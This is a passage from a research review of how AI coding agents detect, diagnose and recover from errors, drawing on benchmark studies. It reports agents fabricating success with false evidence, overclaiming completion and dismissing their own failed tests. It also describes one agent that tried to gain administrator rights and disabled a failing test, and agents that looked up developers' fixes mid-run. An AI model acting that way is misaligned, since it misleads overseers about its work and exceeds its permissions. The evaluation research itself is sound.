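Part of the contrast may come from how the team defined a response, though. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first visible sign of the error often comes after lock-in. If lock-in was at step 12, an agent that saw an error at step 16 and worked on it until step 40 would count as not responding. There must be many such agents, because 24% of the failed runs consist mainly of repair attempts after lock-in by agents that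 knew something was wrong.

By a rough calculation, timing alone could explain the whole difference between 92% and 37%. The 92% must refer only to successful runs with a sign of an error, since only 74% of successful runs had one. The calculation assumes that the 37% likewise refers only to failed runs with a sign, and that agents in both groups respond in 92% of runs where a sign appears before lock-in. If a sign appeared that early in 40% of these failed runs, agents would respond in 0.92 × 0.40, or about 37%, of them.

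The published results don't include the true share with an early sign. It could well be above 40%, because an agent might also see and respond to signs of earlier, less important errors. In that case some of the contrast would remain. A fairer test would check whether agents respond within, say, five steps of the first sign, regardless of lock-in. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotated runs, so other researchers could try this.

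Recovery length has a similar problem. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should stop or rethink their diagnosis when a recovery goes on too long. But an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds and otherwise continues until the agent gives up or reaches a limit, so failed attempts would tend to be longer even if every extra step had a fair chance of success.

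In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a rule in advance so that they don't have to rely on the outcome. They gave eight models bug-fixing tasks in environments with a deliberate fault, such as a read-only source folder. For the read-only folder, an agent has enough evidence that it should realize it needs outside help once the system has refused an edit and the agent has either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions.

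Where the fault required such help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they had used all 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5 but kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. So agents sometimes fail to act on evidence, even when the researchers don't choose the crucial moment in hindsight.

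Many agents that use up all their steps probably know they are stuck but lack an acceptable way to stop, so running out of steps isn't always a failure to revise a belief. When the team added a tool for asking a human for help, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool's instructions mention persistent faults, which may have helped some agents recognize one, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

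### Recovering from failed edits and repeated errors

Yang and colleagues published some of the earliest figures on recovery in 2024, when they counted the edits that SWE-agent's editor rejected for errors such as wrong indentation. The editor rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of 2,294 runs with GPT-4 Turbo. Any attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

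Across all the runs, 810 series of failed edits ended with a successful edit, while 555 ended with the agent doing something else. The series that ended in success averaged about 2.2 failed edits, and the others about 5.6. GPT-4o sorted 248 unsolved runs by the reason for failure and attributed 23.4% of them to loops of failed edits.

Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so edits that have already failed once are harder on average. The fall from 90.5% to 57.2% therefore does not show that a failure made the agent worse at editing.

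A recovery in these figures is a successful retry rather than a revised diagnosis, because a rejected edit is not evidence against the agent's diagnosis. The loops show that agents could get stuck even when the error message was about the edit itself.

Yang and colleagues also observed that agents did little new exploration after their first approach failed. The failure was often clear by about turn 20, when 20 or more turns could still remain. The agents mostly used those turns to make further edits in the same area. The team suggested that the models had too much text to process or favored short-term progress, but did not test either explanation.

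Chen, Ma and Jiang counted error messages of all kinds, not only those from failed edits. The solve rate was 58.6% in runs with one or two Python errors, slightly higher than in runs with none, and fell to 22.6% in runs with more than 20. A few errors may be a good sign, since a script that reproduces a bug often prints an error message. Large numbers of errors probably reflect difficult tasks as well as poor responses to earlier errors.

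The team also measured how often the same error message recurred within a run. A message about a missing module recurred in 14.0% of cases, while one kind of database error recurred in 57.7%. A message could recur because the agent retried blindly, or equally because it tried a different hypothesis each time and ran the same test to check it.

### Claims of success after a failure

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success, in which the agent claims to have finished and supports the claim with false evidence, in 26% of the failed runs. It was the main activity after lock-in in 15% of the failed runs. About 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the step of lock-in itself. The team concludes that fabrication is a response to a failure the agent cannot undo, not a cause of failure.

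The timing is only weak evidence for this. An agent that invents a result has usually stopped working on the real problem, so annotators have a reason to place lock-in at that step. Some of these agents might have recovered if they had kept working.

How an error reaches the model also affects what the model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a small test in which two Qwen3 models needed data from a service that refused them access, so any result file they wrote would be fabricated. The smaller model wrote a file in two of its six tasks, and the larger one in three of six. When the researchers added a layer that changed how the error was delivered, neither model wrote a file, and both reported the problem every time. Access was impossible in both conditions, so the impossibility of a task alone does not explain why a model fabricates a result.

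Newer models still falsely report success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its reports on the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors in coding. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine recent models on long chains of programming requests and found that failing agents often checked their work only against their own expectations, then stopped early and reported success.

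The last message of a run is a poor source for studying an agent's hypotheses, because the agent may write there that it found the cause of an error and fixed it when its earlier steps show neither.

### Errors that newer agents do not notice

The models in Zhao and colleagues' study passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Newer models do much better on such work. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But a lower failure rate does not show that they handle their remaining errors differently.

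*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including some using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of 73 tasks, the agent built a software feature and then extended it in one or more further stages. It was never told whether its earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Language models assigned these labels, and a researcher who checked a sample of 60 agreed with 56.

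As in the website run, the agents received no message about the error, so they would have had to look for it. They did not look much harder after a failed stage than after a successful one. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failure and 15.3% after a success.

In other cases, the agents saw evidence of a problem but explained it away. In 367 stages, the agent stopped although its own last test had failed. In 321 of these, it said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. An agent can check whether a failure predated its work by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage, but the agents had done this in only 23 of the 321 stages.

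Many of these dismissals may still have been correct, though the agents rarely had good grounds for them. Of the stages that ended with a failed test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, only slightly below the 50.4% for all stages.

Noticing an error may not be enough to correct it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models continue from the same saved errors. This makes the comparison fairer, because different agents normally make different mistakes. The agents used tools for tasks such as customer service and did not write software. The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. These rates are low partly because a full recovery also required finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the error.

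In one of the three settings, telling the agents that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. Repair guidance raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, all on errors with a known fix. The agents in FeatureArc repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed, possibly because the errors that are easiest to notice are also the easiest to repair.

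An agent can complete a task without recovering from its error. In another setting of the same study, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained.

Training can improve recovery. Xie and colleagues saved the state of the computer after failed attempts by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and had a stronger model repair the damage. They trained the small model on the successful repairs and then on its own attempts to recover from its failures. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It also recovered more often than a version trained with standard reinforcement learning in all five categories of error the team examined. But each recovery exercise began with a prompt to recover, so the model had less practice at noticing an error without being told.

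## What passing tests show about the agent's diagnosis

A patch that passes the hidden tests gets the same benchmark score whether the agent found the cause of the bug, treated a symptom, tried edits until one worked, or remembered the developers' fix from its training.

Passing patches do not always fix the reported problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some rejections were for poor style, which is not evidence against the diagnosis, but others were because the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own. The share of passing patches with a faulty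 repair is therefore lower than half, but not negligible.

Weak hidden tests are part of the reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that check too little of the requested behavior, so an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

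### Comparing passing runs with one another

Sahoo and colleagues designed AgentLens to distinguish orderly successes from disorderly ones. They collected OpenHands runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. These tasks have 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones. AgentLens scores a run as follows:

1. Label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, using the rules described earlier.
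2. Choose other passing runs on the same task, normally five, to serve as a reference. The run never forms part of its own reference.
3. Merge equivalent steps from these runs, such as two similar searches or two views of overlapping lines in a file. Where the runs differ, the reference branches. The result is a graph in which each path from start to finish is a known way to solve the task.
4. Compare the run with the graph and calculate a score from 0 to 100.

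The score has six components:

| Component | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | Share of the steps on the best-matching path that the run also contains |
| Coherence | 25% | Forward moves compared with backtracks, with a penalty for blind retries |
| Stage completeness | 18% | Share of the reference's kinds of step that the run matches at least once |
| Workflow similarity | 12% | Whether the labels come in a similar order |
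| Structural alignment | 10% | Whether the individual steps match, in roughly the same order |
| Outcome | 10% | Full marks for passing, none for failing |

Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were "Ideal", with a score of at least 70, 785 (69.1%) were "Solid", with a score of at least 47 but below 70, and 122 (10.7%) were "Lucky", with a score below 47.

The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Lucky share of 18.7%, although it is newer than Opus 4.5. About half of Opus 4.6's Lucky runs were very short ones in which the agent never checked its fix.

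AgentLens also sorts the Lucky runs into five kinds:

| Kind of Lucky run | Runs | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Blind retries, cycles and other repeated work |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Few of the edits found in the reference |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps, none of them wasted, and no verification |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A different approach from the reference runs |
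| Excessive exploration | 5 | A long run with unfocused reading |

Blind retries were slightly less common in Lucky runs (39.3%) than in Ideal runs (44.5%). When they occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps per instance in Lucky runs but only 2.7 in Ideal runs, so the difference is that the agent stopped retrying sooner in Ideal runs.

### What the tiers miss

The score can penalize an agent for revising its hypothesis, because coherence counts a return to the code as a backtrack. A run loses 5 points for a second round of exploring, editing and testing, whether the agent has a new hypothesis or keeps the old one, unless AgentLens identifies the edits as blind retries.

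Further rounds of backtracking would lower coherence only toward two thirds, so the total penalty would stay below about 8 points. A penalty of that size could push a borderline run into a lower tier, but it could not by itself turn an Ideal run into a Lucky one. Loops back to earlier work were more common in Ideal runs (47.6%) than in Lucky ones (18.0%), probably because the Ideal runs were longer and more thorough.

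An unusual solution can also score low. On the task sphinx-10323, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix, much as Zeller's debugging method recommends. The run scored 37 because it contained only 11.3% of the steps in the reference. On django-11066, GPT-4.1 made the correct one-line change at step 6 and saw the tests pass at step 43, but needlessly kept exploring until step 100.

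Other Lucky runs are hard to interpret. One task, requests-1724, accounts for 16 of the 122, and Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on it with no edits to the source code. In one of these, GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. The hidden tests should fail on unchanged code, so either the record is missing an edit or the tests passed for some other reason. Sahoo and colleagues attribute passes with incomplete fixes to gaps in the test suites, but AgentLens labels a fix incomplete based on its small overlap with other runs, without testing the patch further.

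The boundaries between the tiers are partly conventional. Sahoo and colleagues chose 70 as the cutoff for the strongest runs. They took 47 from a pilot study, where a cutoff of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. But the pilot used a different score, which ignores the outcome and compares how the kinds of step are distributed across the early, middle and late parts of the run.

That other score separates passing from failing runs only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.766. This means a randomly chosen passing run would outscore a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding the most similar passing run did slightly better (0.805). Neither figure measures whether the Lucky runs had worse diagnoses. The Lucky share also depends on the choice of reference runs, falling from 10.7% to 8.3% when the team rebuilt the references from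 a different selection. The 10.7% is best understood as a rough share of successes with wasteful, unchecked or unusual records.

### The right file and the wrong repair

Hidden tests can also expose a faulty repair that the agent's own tests missed. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved even though each gold patch changes at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had expected each task to take less than an hour. The researchers compared each gold patch with the patch from the best-performing agent, which had found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten.

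In ten tasks, the agent repaired the code at the wrong architectural level, for instance by changing code that uses a faulty value instead of the code that produces it. In the other two, one agent abandoned a correct fix and another used the wrong commands for the typesetting system TeX. The patches ran and passed the agents' own tests.

The task matplotlib-23476 is a good example. On some high-resolution screens, the charting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution, measured in dots per inch (DPI), and keeps the original number in a separate variable. A program can save the figure to a file and load it later. The bug is that matplotlib saves the doubled number, takes it for the original when it loads the figure, and doubles it again. For a figure that starts at 100 DPI, the numbers would be:

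| Event | With the bug | With the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Program creates the figure | 100 | 100 |
| Screen shows it | 200 | 200 |
| Program saves it | 200 | 100 |
| Program loads it and the screen shows it | 400 | 200 |

The gold patch adds three lines to `figure.py` that restore the original number before saving. The best agent took 61 steps, found `figure.py` and understood that the doubling was involved. It then edited four files of display code to stop the doubling. But matplotlib should do the doubling on such a screen, and the mistake is in what it saves.

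The agent's hypothesis was therefore close to the truth, and many tests would not have distinguished the two. If the agent loaded the figure on the same kind of screen and checked its resolution, the test could pass with either repair. Reading the resolution stored in the saved file would distinguish the repairs. If only the display code were changed, the file would probably still contain 200, and the figure would open at twice the intended resolution on an ordinary screen.

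Some of the 12 tasks may have unfair tests, so not all of them are clear cases of poor diagnosis. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found that 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation and 18.8% had tests for behavior the description did not mention. For example, the hidden tests for sympy-18199 cover three bugs, but the description covers only one. Tasks that every agent fails seem especially likely to have such faults. On django-10999, the agent appears to have made the fix the bug report suggested, while the developers redesigned the code.

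METR found fewer problems of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's figure is probably much higher because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The set of 12 tasks also depends on which agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, with one run each, and newer agents may solve some of them.

### Tests that share the agent's assumptions

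An agent usually writes its code and its tests from the same understanding of the task. If it misunderstands what the program should do, it can build the mistake into both, and the tests will pass.

Wang and colleagues measured how well agents' own tests predicted the results of hidden tests on FeatureArc, where agents extend a software feature in stages. The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of the stages. In 52.7% of those, the agent's code also passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. These figures imply that agents finished on a passing test in about 77% of the stages they got right and 70% of those they got wrong, so a final passing test is very weak evidence of a correct solution.

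Broader tests helped only a little. When the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, the stage passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. In 239 stages, the agent had no earlier failure to deal with, checked every requirement and saw its test pass, but still failed the hidden tests. The most common reason, in 54.4% of these stages, was faulty logic or a misread specification. Wang and colleagues looked at the first failed expectation in 60 such stages and found that in 34, a specification given to the agent had explicitly stated the correct behavior.

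Testing may still be useful despite these results. Agents tend to keep editing until their tests pass, so a test might catch several mistakes during a run and still pass at the end, whether or not the final code is right. The final result is therefore weak evidence of what the agent learned from earlier test results.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied the tests that six models wrote on SWE-bench Verified. They compared assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false, with print statements, which display a value for the agent to read. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per solved task.

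More than half of the assertions required an exact expected value, which the agent generally had to work out itself. Printing a value requires no such expectation and may be more useful for diagnosis. In the invented missing-order bug, printing the stored time would reveal the wrong date even if the agent blamed the month's limit.

The same team ran the experiment on test-writing prompts that Rombaut cites. GPT-5.2 originally wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 359 of 500. When prompted to write them, it did so on nearly every task and again solved 359. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, which could be random variation, since the team ran each prompt only once per task. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write test files, a difference that could also be due to chance. Agents could still run the project's existing tests and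 quick checks of their own, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files.

Independent tests can reveal much more than an agent's own tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent-written program similar to `make`, a tool that builds software from source code. The program passed all the agents' tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. When the researchers used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, they found missing features that took about another week to implement and debug.

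### Remembered fixes

An agent that remembers the developers' fix can find the file, make the change and run a test that passes, all in the recommended order, without needing a hypothesis about the bug. It might even name the correct cause before editing. Because no result led it to that cause, the run is not evidence that the agent can diagnose a bug.

This problem, which researchers call contamination, is one of the two main reasons SWE-bench Verified lost its value in 2026. The other is faulty tests, and contamination makes that problem worse, because a model that saw the fix in training may know details that a hidden test requires and the bug report leaves out. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly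 reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

Models can recall tasks and their fixes very precisely. Given a task's number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that Django's developers had added to fix the bug. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's number to reproduce the description and the patch, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and the comment above it for astropy-13236, which is also in AgentLens. Memory could therefore partly explain Opus 4.5's very low share of Lucky runs, though nobody has tested this.

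In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for recall across the whole benchmark by showing models progressively more of each task description and checking whether their answers contained details missing from the prompt. Each model gave clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The first figure may overstate how often models remembered fixes, because it includes answers that only name an affected file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes work out.

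The team then disguised the code without changing what it does, mainly by renaming files, classes and functions. This lowered the solve rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the team tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. On django-11999, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same patch both times. For the two models whose actions the team categorized, more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the code.

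Part of this effect may come from losing familiar names, which would also slow down a human expert who had never seen the fix. The disguise does not seem to make every task harder, since GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 tasks newer than the model (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. With so few tasks solved, though, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Agents appear to rely more on memory for difficult tasks. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), leaving out contaminated tasks lowered the solve rates of the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, all ten rates fell by more than 20%, although that group has fewer than 50 tasks.

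Contamination is more severe in some benchmarks than in others. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, also uses public bugs with public fixes. It compared 155 passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 102 overlapped with them only partly or not at all. If agents relied on memory, they would be expected to do better on older bugs and on bugs in more popular projects, but they did not. *SWE Atlas* (2026) likewise found that passing solutions differed from the gold patches far more than memorized copies would. These checks are good evidence against copying, but an agent could remember the cause of a bug and still write its own fix.

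Agents can also look up a fix during the run. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These measures don't remove what a model learned in training.

Researchers can sometimes detect recall by checking whether an agent's reasoning includes something it has not yet seen, as when GPT-5.2 referred to a parameter from a later release of Django. Partial recall is harder to detect, because an agent that remembers only which function was at fault still has to find and read it. Its record could look the same as that of an agent that worked out the cause from the code.

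## Tests that score the diagnosis alone

Repair benchmarks score the patch, so researchers can only infer the agent's hypothesis from it. Some newer benchmarks instead score the agent's stated cause of a failure against a known cause, which measures its final hypothesis directly. An agent can't raise its score by hiding a symptom, and one that understands the bug isn't marked down if it would have written a faulty fix.

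The score covers only the agent's final hypothesis. An agent that names the right cause may have suspected it from the first step or only after rejecting three others, so researchers still need the trajectory to study how agents revise their hypotheses.

### Naming the faulty code in distributed systems

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. In these systems, a fault in one component often causes a visible symptom in another. The agent gets the incident report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix. It has to return the blocks of code that caused the failure, with a file, function and line numbers for each, and a short explanation.

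Three annotators identified the correct blocks from the developers' fix for each failure, leaving out test changes and cleanup. Half of the blocks are no more than four lines long, and 55 of the failures involve more than one block. The main score, block coverage, is the share of the correct blocks that the agent's answer reaches, so finding one of two blocks scores 50%.

The team tested 17 configurations, with three attempts at each failure. Thirteen of them used different models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal scaffold from the developers of SWE-agent. These are some of the results:

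| Model in Mini-SWE-Agent | Correct files found | Correct blocks found | Share of named blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are too close to rank. Both often find the right file but not all the faulty code in it, and both also name a lot of code that is not at fault. GPT-6 Astra lists an average of 3.3 blocks per answer, compared with 1.8 in the reference answers. Some of the extra blocks may be rival hypotheses that the agent could not rule out, and others may be unnecessary parts of a single explanation, but the score does not distinguish between them.

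The scaffold and its prompt affect how much code an agent names. GPT-5.2-Codex named 2.3 blocks per answer in Mini-SWE-Agent and 1.6 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Its block coverage was about ten points lower in Codex CLI, perhaps partly because it listed fewer candidates there.

### Whether a missed block means a wrong diagnosis

An agent could understand a failure and still blame a different line than the annotators did. To see how often this happens, Jiang and colleagues read 20 GPT-5.4 answers that found none of the correct blocks. Nine had a wrong hypothesis, and seven had an incomplete explanation. The other four explained the whole failure correctly but placed the fault at another point where a developer could plausibly have intervened.

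The team also had two AI models review 178 missed blocks from all 17 configurations. Both reviewers judged an estimated 4.5% of missed blocks to be correct diagnoses. One reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, by itself put the figure at 16.3%, so the true rate could be higher. Either way, most low scores seem to reflect a real gap in the diagnosis.

A small experiment suggests that the diagnosis also matters for the repair. For six bugs, the team gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a bad one or none at all, with three attempts each:

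| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that edited a correct block |
|---|---|
| Good (high block coverage) | 9 of 18 |
| None | 2 of 18 |
| Bad (no correct blocks) | 0 of 18 |

The difference between a bad diagnosis and no diagnosis is too small to mean much, but the good diagnoses clearly helped, even though the agent still edited other code in half of the attempts.

Agents' performance probably owes little to remembering the fixes. On 66 bug reports that did not name the faulty file or function, GPT-5.4 found 46.7% of the correct functions when it could read the code and 21.1% when it could not. Adding the bug's public reference number did not help. In early runs, agents looked up the real fix in the project's later history, so the researchers removed that history and reran the affected attempts.

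### Reports that do not name the code

The agents did much better when the report named the faulty function. Among the failures without a usable stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when a program fails), 16 had a report that named the function, and the best configuration found 94.8% of the correct blocks in these. Another 42 had a report that named none of the faulty functions, files or classes, and the best score on these was 65.6%.

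Jiang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the report shapes the agent's first hypothesis and that agents have limited ability to revise it. But even an agent that revised its hypotheses perfectly would find a case easier when the report names the faulty function, because it would have less code to search.

Agents also give different answers when they attempt the same problem more than once. The team calls a bug flaky if an agent's block coverage varies by more than 20 percentage points across its three attempts. By this measure, 14 of the 120 bugs were flaky for GPT-6 Astra, 19 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for the least stable models. For GPT-5.5, 12 of the 42 bugs with neither a stack trace nor a helpful report were flaky, compared with 2 of the 16 whose reports named the function.

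On 16 bugs, GPT-5.5 found every correct block in at least one attempt but not in all three, so it could make the diagnosis but not reliably. Small differences in what the agent searches for can change its diagnosis. In one ZooKeeper failure, the same model searched the same logs in two runs. In one run it searched for messages about elections and attributed the failure to the code that manages connections. In the other it searched for errors and exceptions, which led it to the faulty function.

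### ZooKeeper-2845

The paper's main example is also from ZooKeeper, a service that keeps shared data consistent across a group of servers. Each server has a copy of the data in memory and a log of changes on disk. The servers elect a leader, and a majority of them must agree on the data. An earlier version of the code had made elections faster by keeping the in-memory copy instead of reloading it, which introduced this bug:

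1. Server C, the leader, writes a change to its log. Servers A and B restart before they receive it.
2. A and B form a new majority without the change.
3. C rejoins them with the copy it kept in memory. This copy does not include the change, so C appears to match the others although its log is ahead.
4. C later restarts, replays its log and applies the change. It now has data that A and B lack.

The function that keeps the old copy is `shutdown`, in `ZooKeeperServer.java` in the `server` folder. The report describes elections and disagreement between servers, which points instead to the code one folder down, in `server/quorum`.

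Two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex began with similar searches for the retained database. In one, the agent then read the code that loads the database and synchronizes the servers, blamed the synchronization and missed `shutdown`. In the other, it also searched for code that clears the database or shuts the server down, which led it to the right function.

The hypothesis in the first run was plausible, and as far as is known, nothing the agent read contradicted it. The agent could have challenged it by asking why C's memory and log differed before synchronization began. In the second run, the agent searched further and reached the code that explains the difference. It may have been testing its explanation or just searching more widely.

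Two details complicate this example. The bug report's title already names the retained database as the cause, so the agent mainly had to find the responsible code rather than work out how the failure happened. The paper also gives two versions of the correct answer. One contains only the `shutdown` function, and the other adds a block from `QuorumPeer.java`, which is in the `quorum` folder. If the longer version is right, a run that stayed in that folder was searching near part of the cause.

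### Does late recovery measure revision?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis. Their evidence is a measure called late recovery, which they calculated for 124 runs. A run counts as a late recovery if none of the files in its final diagnosis are among the first two source files the agent inspected. The paper reports the total and the figure for successful runs, which together give the rest of this table:

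| | Successful runs | Unsuccessful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late recovery | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| No late recovery | 71 | 27 | 98 |
| Total | 80 | 44 | 124 |

Only 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%) were late recoveries. Most of the other 71 probably began in or near the right file and had nothing to recover from. The agents therefore seem to have often made a good start, but these 71 runs give little evidence about what happens after a bad one.

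The paper does not report how many runs began in the wrong place, so the rate of recovery can only be estimated. If the 71 successful runs all began in the right place and the 44 unsuccessful ones all began in the wrong place, then adding the 9 runs that recovered gives 53 that began wrong, of which 17% ended with a correct diagnosis. If only half of the unsuccessful runs began wrong, the recovery rate would be 9 of 31, or 29%.

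Late recovery was more common in unsuccessful runs (39%) than in successful ones. "Recovery" is a misleading name for those 17 unsuccessful runs, because the agent moved away from its first files and still failed. Some of these agents may have replaced one wrong hypothesis with another.

Moving to a new file is also only a rough sign of a revision. An agent may read two files to understand the code before it has any hypothesis, in which case a later move does not revise one. It may also revise its diagnosis without leaving the file. The paper acknowledges that the measure does not prove the agent reasoned by backtracking.

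These runs are also weak evidence about the strongest models. The paper does not name the models behind the 124 runs, but 103 of the runs used the scaffold OpenCode. The team reports running only GPT-5.2-Codex, o4-mini and Qwen3.6 Max in OpenCode, so at most 21 runs could have come from GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

The task gives agents few chances to revise a hypothesis. The prompts favor reading code over running long tests, and many of the failures are hard to reproduce. An agent that never sees a failed test may keep a wrong hypothesis because nothing has contradicted it. A better measure would start with runs in which the agent first stated a wrong cause, and count how often it changed its diagnosis after seeing evidence against it. The team has published the records of all 6,120 scored attempts, so other researchers could do this.

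### Choosing measurements of a faulty robot

*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) presents a more controlled test of diagnosis. A program inserts one or two known faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot. The agent cannot see the code. It gets a description of the system, the result of one drive and a list of possible causes, including combinations of two faults. It can then use up to 12 points on measurements, called probes. For example, a status report uses 1 point and a drive along a long straight uses 2.

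The simulator can calculate what each probe would show under each possible cause. Dan calls this result the cause's signature. A probe can separate two causes only if their signatures differ. A probe that separates them is a discriminating test in the sense used earlier.

Dan compares the agents with two reference methods that get every signature. Both begin with the full list of causes and remove any whose signature differs from an observed result, a procedure known as exact inference. One method picks its probes at random. The other picks the probe with the highest expected information gain per point:

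gain per point = (H(S) − E[H(S | o)]) / cost

Here S is the set of causes still possible, o is the probe's result, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the causes are equally likely, H(S) is the base-2 logarithm of their number. With 12 causes left, the entropy is about 3.58 bits. A probe that leaves 6 causes whatever its result reduces this to about 2.58 bits, a gain of 1 bit. If the probe uses 2 points, the gain is 0.5 bits per point. A probe with the same signature for all 12 causes gains nothing.

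One of Opus 5.5's runs shows how an agent can go wrong without these signatures. The robot had two faults. Its heading gain, which controls how hard it steers back to its route, was ten times too low, and a cap that should slow it down in turns was missing. Opus tested the robot on a long straight and saw that it never exceeded its rated speed, so it ruled out the missing cap. But another line of code also limits the robot's speed, so the result would have been the same with or without the cap.

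Opus then had the robot drive a mission in rotated coordinates. The robot turned almost four full circles and never finished. Opus attributed this to the low heading gain and gave that as the only fault, with a confidence of 0.5. In the simulator, a robot with only that fault would have completed the mission, so the result was evidence against Opus's answer, but Opus had no way to look up what its hypothesis predicted.

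### Why exact inference does so much better

The main results cover 44 tasks with one fault and 50 with two:

| Method | Signatures available | One fault correct | Both faults correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected information gain | All | 44 of 44 | 50 of 50 |
| Random probes with exact inference | All | 22 of 44 | 47 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 32 of 44 | 10 of 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 34 of 44 | 2 of 50 |
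| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None | 10 of 44 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a simulator tool | On request | 44 of 44 | 50 of 50 |

Opus chose its measurements well, despite what the 47 out of 50 for random probes might suggest. When Dan applied exact inference to the probes Opus had chosen, the result was correct on 94% of all tasks. In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers, the probes and the signatures together were enough to identify the cause.

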